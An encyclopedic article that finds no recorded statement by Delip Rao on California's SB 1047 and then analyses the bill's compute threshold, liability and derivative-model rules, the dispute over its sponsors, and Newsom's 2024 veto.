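# Delip Rao and California's SB 1047 AI bill

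## Who Delip Rao is, what SB 1047 was, and what Rao is known to have written

Delip Rao is a machine-learning researcher who works on natural language processing and comments on AI on X as @deliprao. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Rao is sometimes described as an opponent of the bill. That may be right, but no statement by him about it has turned up. His known posts are about open models and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

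### Rao's career

Rao came to AI through research on text. In *Delip Rao*, a first-person career profile, he lists graduate study at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and then at Johns Hopkins University, which he left in 2011 with a master's degree and an unfinished doctorate. He spent the next year and a half at Twitter, working on spam, phishing and impersonation among other problems, and most of 2014 at Amazon, working on language understanding for the voice assistant Alexa. A speaker biography, O'Reilly's *Delip Rao* (2019), describes him as the first machine-learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team. He then founded a consulting company, Joostware, and in 2016 the Fake News Challenge, a non-profit effort that recruited programmers and AI researchers to work on fact-checking. By the time of a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Fighting Fake News and Deep Fakes with Machine Learning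 with Delip Rao* (2019), he was vice president of research at a company called the AI Foundation and had co-written *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch*, a book on building language software with a popular programming library. Penn NLP's *People*, the staff page of the University of Pennsylvania's language-processing group, lists him as a PhD student. His publication record in the field's main archive, *Delip Rao*, has a gap between 2011 and 2023, followed by a series of papers with Pennsylvania colleagues, including Chris Callison-Burch and Eric Wong.

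### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 applied to developers of very large AI models, which it called "covered models". The main test was whether training the model took more than 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer. According to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half that threshold, as of April 2024. The bill was therefore written for the next generation of models, and most of the people arguing about it had never trained a model near the threshold.

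Developers above that line had to guard against "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophic damage such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in losses from specified causes. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a letter to the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, Marcus gives these examples: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI models committing serious felonies on their own. Marcus supported the bill and stresses that it asked for reasonable safeguards and did not require developers to eliminate the risk.

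The bill would have required developers to write a plan for preventing such harm and send it to the state attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney general could then have held developers liable over models they directly controlled. Wiener's page on the California State Senate site also lists some less contentious provisions. The state would have built CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and academic researchers, and set up an advisory council to support safe open-source AI. Cloud-computing companies and frontier developers would also have had to publish their prices and avoid price discrimination.

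An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People usually modify one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller amount of data. Any copy or modified version, fine-tuned or not, is a derivative model. These models mattered even to people who would never have come near the threshold themselves. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that critics feared greater liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing them.

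The bill moved through the legislature with large majorities. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gives the dates and the counts:

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
| 15 August | Wiener amends it substantially after advice from industry |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48 to 16 |
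| 29 August | The Senate votes on the amended text and passes it, 30 to 9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Some of the bill's support came from the X-risk community, meaning the researchers, campaigners and funders who treat human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI as a serious near-term risk. Newsom (2024) objected partly to the bill's threshold, asking in *SB 1047 Veto Message* whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks.

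*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a version of the bill that would have created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee these models. The August amendments removed that body and a penalty for perjury. Anyone who criticized SB 1047 in the spring was therefore criticizing a different bill from the one that reached Newsom, so the label "opponent of SB 1047" is hard to check against any text without a date or a quotation.

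### Looking for Rao's view of the bill

Rao would most naturally have made a long argument about SB 1047 in his newsletter, but the dated posts in its archive run from July 2020 to August 2022, and the last came out a year and a half before Wiener introduced the bill. The posts show a settled wariness of big claims about AI. The early issues criticize the excitement over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and one argues that comparing such models with the human brain is a mistake. This wariness is about what the technology can do, and someone who shares it could either support state regulation of the largest developers or consider it a waste of time.

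Rao is also missing from a list of reactions to the bill on X. The list draws on a search for "sb 1047" from 28 April to 5 May 2024, when criticism of the bill was first spreading there, and sorts posts by 35 authors under 11 complaints. The complaint with the most posts, 11, is that the bill would hurt open-source and small developers and favor big technology companies. Rao's absence is only weak evidence that he said nothing about the bill, because the list covers eight days of a fight that lasted nearly eight months, and the search would miss anyone who wrote "the California AI bill" instead of the bill's number.

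Press coverage does not show where Rao stood on the bill. Fortune (2024) named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, but not Rao, as prominent AI figures who had come out against it that July. The article also lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a critic. Rao has a thin connection to the firm, since his career profile advertises a service assessing AI companies for investors and Andreessen Horowitz is one of the firms it names. But doing technical assessments for a firm does not mean sharing its politics, and the profile does not mention regulation.

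The list of reactions on X includes a post from the account @rao_hacker_one, which belongs to Arun Rao, not Delip Rao. The post is listed under the prediction that companies would leave California, so crediting it to Delip Rao gives him an argument that he is not known to have made. Some of Delip Rao's reputation as an opponent of the bill may have started with this mix-up, but there is no evidence either way.

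### What Rao wrote about open models, OpenAI and Anthropic

Four of Rao's posts on X come near the subject. They are known from an aggregator's archive, so the surrounding conversation may be missing.

The earliest of the four is a post from July 2024, when SB 1047 had passed the Senate and was waiting on the Assembly. It is the only one written while the bill was pending. Rao wrote about open models and the "levels" OpenAI had begun using to rank the capabilities of AI systems. He was plainly following and commenting on AI news that month, but the post is not about the bill.

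In January 2025 Rao complained that closed work makes claims impossible to trust. If a company keeps its model and methods private, outsiders cannot rerun the experiment and have to take the company's word. The complaint also fits Rao's professional work. The Fake News Challenge was about checking claims. A 2025 paper he co-wrote presents a method for finding errors in a language model's chain of reasoning. The method scores each step using only premises that have already passed a check. Another paper he co-wrote, from 2026, collects 2.8 million scientific claims from the summaries of research grants, partly so that other researchers can build tools to verify them.

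The March 2025 post was about OpenAI's call to ban Chinese models. This was also partly a question about open models, since some of the strongest Chinese systems were open-weight and a ban could have cut American developers off from them. In February 2026, Rao wrote that he disliked many of the policies of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but he condemned the Pentagon's threat against it.

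Taken together, the posts show a preference for open models and a distrust of OpenAI. Neither is a reliable guide to Rao's view of SB 1047, and the distrust of OpenAI is the less reliable of the two because OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta, whose open-weight releases the bill's critics were most anxious to protect, also opposed it.

The preference for open models is better evidence. Someone who held it in 2024 had an obvious reason to worry that the law might make companies hesitate to release their weights, and many people with similar views did oppose the bill for that reason. If Rao was an opponent, this is the most likely reason. But Wiener also said he supported open source, and the bill included an advisory council for it, so a supporter of open models could have wanted changes to the text without wanting the bill to fail. The January 2025 complaint is even slight evidence against his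 opposition, since a researcher tired of taking closed companies at their word might have seen some use in a law that made them give their safety plans to the attorney general.

Rao takes no position in any of the four posts on the 10^26 FLOP threshold, liability, or who should be responsible for a derivative model. The February 2026 post shows that guessing his views is risky. He cared when the government threatened Anthropic, although someone who knew only that he disliked the company's policies might have expected him not to.

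## The bill's size threshold and liability rules, and the objections to them

Opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly to its size threshold, its burden on startups, the liability it placed on developers, and its effect on open-weight models. Critics who made these arguments include Andrew Ng, Jeremy Howard, Quintin Pope and Dean Ball. Rao discusses none of these objections in his known posts, although his preference for open models brings him closest to the one about open-weight models.

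Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, so some objections that were correct in February no longer were by September. Three versions show the main changes. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is the bill as Wiener introduced it on 7 February. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the version of 5 June. Newsom vetoed the final version, which the California Legislature enrolled on 3 September.

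| | 7 February | 5 June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing | Same as June |
| Fine-tuning that makes the new model someone else's responsibility | No amount | More than 25% of the original training compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
| Main standard for developers | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
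| Perjury clause | Yes | Yes | No |

### The compute threshold

The February text covered any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer can estimate the figure in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

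6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is a little over a third of the threshold. To cross it, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

A model could also fall under the bill without reaching 10^26 FLOP. The February text included models of similar performance on common benchmarks, and even a model that scored lower on one benchmark if it had "otherwise similar general capability." By May the comparison was with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This was a serious flaw if the aim was to regulate only the largest developers, because matching the best models of 2024 gets cheaper every year as training methods improve, and the clause would have reached smaller and smaller companies.

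Neil Chilson, a technology-policy researcher, called the clause anti-competitive. A newcomer who matched a large company's model on a small budget would have faced the same compliance costs as the large company. Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, also thought the definition was far too broad and warned that it could turn well-meaning developers into criminals.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and went through its text clause by clause, replied in the spring that a dangerous model is no less dangerous because someone trained it efficiently. This is a good argument, but in June the legislature deleted the performance clause and added a second condition, that the computing used for training had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The new test would miss a model with dangerous abilities that was cheap to train, but developers could easily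 calculate whether a model met it.

The cost condition also meant that the bill's reach would shrink, rather than grow, as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price then halves, a developer has to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applies. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected the price to have fallen far enough by 2027 for the dollar figure to be the real limit. From that year a state agency could have changed the FLOP figure, but the $100 million would have changed only through a yearly adjustment for inflation. The agency could therefore have exempted more models by raising the FLOP figure, but lowering it would not have brought in any developer who spent less than $100 million.

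After June, critics could no longer argue that the bill would come to cover ordinary developers as AI improved, but they could still object that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, as Newsom later did.

### The burden on startups

Most startups would never have had duties under the bill. Even the February text's definition of a developer excluded anyone who builds an application on another company's model. Startups training their own models had reason to worry, because the performance clause might have covered them. The $100 million condition removed that worry for nearly all of them.

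Wiener said at a town hall event that the bill was only about the "absolute largest models," according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. He answered the charge that large technology companies had drafted it to keep out competitors by pointing out that they had not been cheering for it. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for startups training large models.

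The rule requiring uniform published prices was meant to help small companies. By April it had an exception that let cloud companies give free or discounted access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. The exception did not cover startups or frontier developers selling access to their models. Wiener dropped the rule in August after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund was one of the bill's sponsors, so this is a supporter's account, but the final text supports it on the main points.

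The stronger version of the startup objection is about startups that depend on open-weight models like Meta's. If liability made Meta stop releasing its best models, those startups would suffer even though the bill placed no duties on them. Raising the size threshold would not prevent this unless it rose high enough to exempt Meta too.

Wiener's point about big technology companies does not rebut this version of the objection either. Meta might have opposed the bill because it made releasing open models riskier, in which case Meta and the startups had the same complaint. It is hard to say how much the startups stood to lose. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which was below the threshold, so any loss would have come from later models, which Meta might not have released even without the bill. The objection therefore depends on how much liability the bill created.

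### What developers would have been liable for

Under the February text, the developer of a covered model had two options before training. It could certify that it was able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. Otherwise, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to specify the tests the developer would run and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The plan also had to account for what other people might later do to the model. After training, the developer had to run the tests and put safeguards in place before release. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.

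The AI researcher Jessica Taylor did not see how anyone could honestly give such an assurance, because nobody knew how to stop jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Ng objected more generally that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose manufacturer should not have to answer for every harmful machine that someone builds with it.

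Mowshowitz's answer to the jailbreak problem was that developers should assume users will break the restrictions, and should test the model without them. If the unrestricted model cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe, the developer has its assurance, and otherwise it has learned of the danger before release, when it needs to know. This approach works for models that turn out to be harmless, but it offers much less to a developer whose model is very useful and also dangerous without its restrictions, which was the case the bill was written for.

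The legislature relaxed the standard twice. The June text required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence cases, under which conduct is judged against what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. A court judging a developer's care could consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies.

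This also weakened Ng's analogy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in April that state law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. That rule also covers motor manufacturers. Mowshowitz argued that a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would be sued, and would probably lose, with or without SB 1047. The final bill would have added requirements for a written plan and public disclosure, and a clear right for the attorney general to sue. Ng could still object that these measures regulated the technology and not its uses, but no amendment could have settled that disagreement about what the law should be for.

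The perjury clause caused more alarm than anything else in the bill. Under the February version, a developer who certified a model as safe did so under penalty of perjury, and critics said that people could go to prison for a mistake on a form. Supporters replied that prosecutors almost never bring such cases, but this is not very comforting, since a hostile prosecutor could still choose to bring one. A better reply is that, by the April hearing, the bill protected a developer who made a good-faith error in its certification, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, which resolved the objection. Calvin noted that existing law still applied to false statements to a public agency.

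The final text also narrowed the attorney general's powers. Under the February text, the state could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. A court could also order the developer to delete the model. The final text based the fines on computing cost alone and allowed them only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for the next. The attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

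From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a hostile article, acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but said it would still fine AI researchers enough to bankrupt an individual or a small company. The final text does not support this. Apart from penalties for auditors, cluster operators and retaliation against whistleblowers, the fines applied only to developers of covered models, a category limited to those who spent more than $100 million on training or more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

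Some changes, though, made the bill stricter for developers. The final text required developers to publish their safety plans, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed in June.

### Pope's argument about cybercrime

Pope, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the bill's definition of harm. Its figure for catastrophic damage, $500 million, is only 4 percent of yearly cybercrime losses, which are about $12.5 billion. He argued that if a popular model made online criminals slightly more productive, the extra losses could pass $500 million without anything most people would call a catastrophe, and the developer might be liable for large numbers of phishing emails.

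The bill's text does not fit this reading well. The February clause on cyberattacks counted only damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, in a single incident or several related ones, so it would not cover a million unconnected frauds against private individuals. Another clause covered $500 million in damage by a model that commits crimes autonomously, but a swindler who uses a model to write emails is committing the fraud himself. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and criminals were stealing billions of dollars a year before any covered model existed.

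The bill's catch-all clause covered other threats of "comparable severity." Mowshowitz argued that if any $500 million loss were enough, the legislature would have had no reason to write the narrower clauses about infrastructure and autonomous crime. He was probably right, since courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. But the bill never defined severity, and one commenter thought a court could still count ordinary losses.

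The final text gave Pope's reading even less support. The catch-all now covered only "grave harms," and the cyberattack clause required a model to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. The legislature also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It left "comparable severity" undefined, so the drafting was still open to fair criticism. But the $12.5 billion figure does not show that the bill would have made developers pay for everyday cybercrime.

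### Open weights and derivative models

People who download an open-weight model can pass it on or fine-tune it until its safeguards are gone. The developer cannot recall their copies or switch them off.

The February text defined a full shutdown poorly, as stopping the model and all its copies on every machine in the control of "a person," without saying which person. Ball, a policy writer, argued that month in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. If "a person" meant anyone who had downloaded the model, no developer of open-source models could have complied, so Ball's fear was understandable. But the wording could also mean only the copies the developer itself held. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* listed the claim of a literal ban among the "dumb" objections.

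The amendments settled the point. The June text named the original developer and the operators of computing clusters, and the final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. The Assembly privacy committee assured open-source users that their downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch." Mowshowitz thought the critics had it backwards, since open models had received a special exemption. He also admitted that the exemption meant nobody would be able to shut down an open model if that ever became necessary.

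The definition of a derivative model was a harder problem. Under the bill's February text, a modified copy remained a derivative no matter how much someone had changed it, and only an "entirely independently trained" model did not count as one. The original developer kept the duties and also had to consider what outside experts could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

If a company had taken Llama 3.1 405B, or a similar model, and trained it with another 10^27 FLOP, about 26 times the computing Meta used, the result would effectively have been the company's own model. Under the February definition, it would still have been a derivative of Meta's. Pope pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless. Another critic observed that a developer might not be safe even releasing untrained weights, because a stranger could do all the training. The rule also failed on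 safety, because a company that built a dangerous model this way would have had no duties.

Under the June text, fine-tuning a model with more than 25 percent of its original training compute produced a new model, for which the original developer was no longer responsible. People who download a model often do not know how much compute went into training it, so the bill had to make developers disclose the figure. Users could then divide it by four to find the limit, as Mowshowitz notes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

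Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model right at the threshold, the two rules set similar limits, since 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the percentage rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for fine-tuning, while the fixed rule moved responsibility at about an eighth of that. In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum, which protected people doing smaller fine-tuning runs even if computing became very cheap.

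These limits solved the problem of companies that retrain a model almost from scratch. They did little about cheap fine-tuning, which is the method a malicious user would probably choose. The critic Nick Moran compared an open model to a blank book. A developer might leave all chemistry out of the training data, and someone could then fine-tune the model on weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the developer should be responsible in this case, because if a small and inexpensive change is enough to make a weapons assistant, the original model supplied most of the capability. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who saw the same rule as "indefinite liability" for whatever hostile retraining strangers might do.

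By the end, "indefinite liability" overstated what the bill imposed. A developer was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin explained that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have built the dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help. But the bill applied the same standard to open and closed developers, and open developers had fewer ways to meet it. A careful open developer had to think about what strangers might do with its weights for years after release, while a company that kept its model private could watch how people used it and cut them off.

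The final definition also had a drafting fault. The enrolled text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which costs far less. Mowshowitz read the definition as leaving the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant. A developer sued over a $1,000 fine-tune could have argued that it was not a derivative under the literal text, but that argument might have failed because the original model could still have materially enabled the harm.

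### Reactions to the August amendments

Many of the August changes came from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. On Lawfare's podcast, Wiener said he was "not wedded" to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed oversight body, and was open to Anthropic's suggestion to remove it. The host of *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast whose guests included Ball and Calvin, had been ready to withdraw his tentative support because of the power the bill gave regulators. After the amendments, he said he would sign the bill, though he mistakenly believed the Board of Frontier Models had been removed. The legislature abolished the Division but kept the board and expanded it from five members to nine.

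Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that the bill's core problems remained. From the New World quotes her on two of them: the bill had little evidence behind it, and it would harm open-source development by making developers liable for what others did later. In a letter to Wiener, posted on the House Science Committee Democrats' site, she had also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

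Her point about open source was the strongest objection left after the amendments. They had reduced the liability, but a developer could still be responsible for a stranger's cheap modification of its model. The complaint about evidence also still applied, because changing thresholds and penalties could not show whether catastrophic harm was likely enough to justify a law. Her complaint about neglected harms was weaker, since the legislature could deal with deepfakes and discrimination in other bills.

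Rao is not known to have reacted to the June or August amendments. The legislature had met any objection he had to the perjury clause or the performance test before the final vote, but he could have kept opposing the bill until the veto if he objected to making open developers answer for other people's modifications.

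## The dispute over the bill's backers, and Newsom's veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047. Critics charged that a small group preoccupied with human extinction had shaped the bill and wanted to slow AI development. Supporters answered that the bill had much broader backing and that its most powerful opponents had money at stake. Rao is not known to have posted about the sponsors, the X-risk community or the veto.

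### What the co-sponsors did

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The California State Assembly defines a sponsor as whoever developed the bill and advocates its passage, which can be a private group. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023) warn lobbyists that a sponsor often does most of the work of getting a bill passed, including researching the problem, drafting the language and finding a legislator to carry the bill. An outside group that writes a bill is therefore doing what sponsors in Sacramento normally do.

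The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, and the Action Fund is its separate lobbying group. Encode Justice is a youth organization. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* lists testimony by its founder on 2 April and 18 June 2024. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group concerned with sharing the benefits of AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits that group's side with the idea for CalCompute and suggests that someone made a deal to combine what the two sides wanted. That would explain why a bill about catastrophes also included a computing cluster for academics.

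### The charge against the Center for AI Safety

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball wrote that Hendrycks and the center had drafted the bill "in all but name." He traced the center's money to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into extinction risk. Ball wrote that many effective altruists see open-source AI as a threat to all life and want a single lab or the government to control the technology. If he was right, the bill's backers wanted the damage to open models that critics feared.

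Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, made the charge more briefly. Shown a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, he replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

The claim about drafting is probably close to the truth. Ball quotes Calvin saying that the center set up its lobbying group after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Wiener gave a broader account in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 2024). He said that he had published an outline in September 2023, five months before introducing the bill, and that the text came from hundreds of conversations with supporters and critics. Y Combinator was among the first he contacted. Both accounts can be true, because a senator can consult hundreds of people while a sponsor writes the draft.

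The funding totaled about $12.5 million, more than the "nearly $10m" Ball reported. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records $5.16 million for general support in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists another $1.43 million in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $4.03 million that April. An October grant of $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy (2023) called an "exit grant", was meant to cover about a year of operations.

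All of this money went to the center before Wiener introduced the bill, and none of the grant descriptions mentions SB 1047. But the last grant would have supported the center through most of the legislative fight, and Open Philanthropy said the center's work included advocacy. It is fair to say the foundation paid for much of the organization behind the bill, but the grants do not show that it commissioned the bill.

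The evidence about motive is much weaker. Ball's best evidence is the center's early 2024 proposal to strictly regulate models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher. Ball later described the AI safety movement as "pro-science, techno-optimist" and skeptical of massive state intervention, in a post that Astral Codex Ten quotes. That description is hard to reconcile with the charge that the bill's backers wanted to slow AI in general, though they could still have wanted to restrict open models.

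Hendrycks also had a financial conflict of interest. While working on the bill, he co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services to companies the bill covered. After the news site Pirate Wires reported this, he announced that he would divest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million in equity. The criticism was reasonable at the time, but since he gave up that much money, he probably wasn't pushing the bill to get rich.

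### The supporters' answer

The bill's support extended well beyond the Center for AI Safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed it. So did Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*), and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

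Ball's claim that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill was wrong, but some of the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Musk's endorsement was not independent of the bill's sponsors, because Hendrycks was a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. The union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. And people who tell a pollster they support safety rules for large AI companies may not have a view on derivative models.

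Wiener wanted critics to argue about the text. In his July letter he complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it, and he answered their objections in turn, including the claim that AI companies would leave California. His reply, which is a good one no matter who wrote the bill, was that moving would not help them because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters.

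Who backs a bill matters more when the law leaves decisions to officials. Ball argued that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board" setting vague standards. Wiener partly addressed these concerns in August by removing the Frontier Model Division, but the board remained in the bill.

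Supporters also questioned their opponents' motives. Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content." Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, all of which would have faced new costs. The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had written lawmakers long letters with little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Transformer reported that the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, also opposed the bill.

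But many opponents had less obvious interests, or made arguments that can't be answered by pointing to their interests. A coalition argued in a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, that safety researchers rely on open models to study how AI works, so a law that discouraged the release of these models could set back safety. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers accountable, but objected that the drafters had written the rules with companies in mind, although public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

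Astral Codex Ten also argued from the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta that the bill was not regulatory capture, a scheme by large companies to shut out competitors. Their opposition is strong evidence that they had not planned the bill, although a rule can protect large companies even when they dislike it. In 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw possible regulatory capture in calls for more scrutiny of open-weight models. This time companies with closed models do stand to benefit, but that doesn't show who wanted SB 1047 two years earlier.

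### Newsom's reasons

Newsom agreed with much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted." He also rejected the argument that states should not regulate AI's national security risks, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill decided which models to regulate.

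His complaint about size and cost matched what many opponents had said. Wiener had already defended the threshold in his July letter, writing that developers had tested the public models of the time for highly hazardous capabilities and that all of those models were below 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore roughly marked the limit of the available evidence. That is a sensible reason to exempt existing models, but the tests provide little evidence about a small model that someone might train in 2027 with better methods.

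Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more so, and that the public could get a "false sense of security." Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader bill, but most opponents wanted a narrower one or none. Newsom was faulting the bill for a gap that the legislature had widened in June, when it deleted the performance clause that critics had attacked. Astral Codex Ten wrote that nobody wanted the bill rejected on these grounds. That may be an exaggeration, but Ng, Howard and Ball were not asking the legislature to cover more models.

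Newsom's point about deployment was much closer to theirs. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Ng had also wanted to regulate applications, and Jeffries had suggested rules for autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. Such rules work when the user is a hospital or a bank, which regulators can find and inspect, but they do much less about the cases SB 1047 was written for. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a terrorist group that fine-tunes a model is unlikely to comply with California's rules on using it.

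Newsom's call for evidence resembled Lofgren's complaint. He wanted regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' ongoing risk analyses. A later California State Assembly analysis calls this the "evidence dilemma": lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Newsom did not really resolve it, since he wanted to act before a catastrophe but also to have better evidence first. SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their models and publish safety plans.

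Newsom did not mention open-weight models, startups or a developer's liability for what other people do with its model in his veto message. His concern about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public could cover all three, but he did not address Lofgren's point about open source, the strongest objection left after the amendments.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's final votes met that threshold in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly.

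Many supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reasons. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed pressure from the technology industry. Astral Codex Ten singled out the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against Newsom's recall and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. These facts are suggestive but do not show that the donation caused the veto. Supporters were inferring Newsom's motive from his donors, much as Ball had inferred the sponsors' motives from their funders.

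### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li would lead the group. Li had vocally opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz was among the backers of her AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million. The bill's supporters therefore had some reason to expect a report that would set the issue aside.

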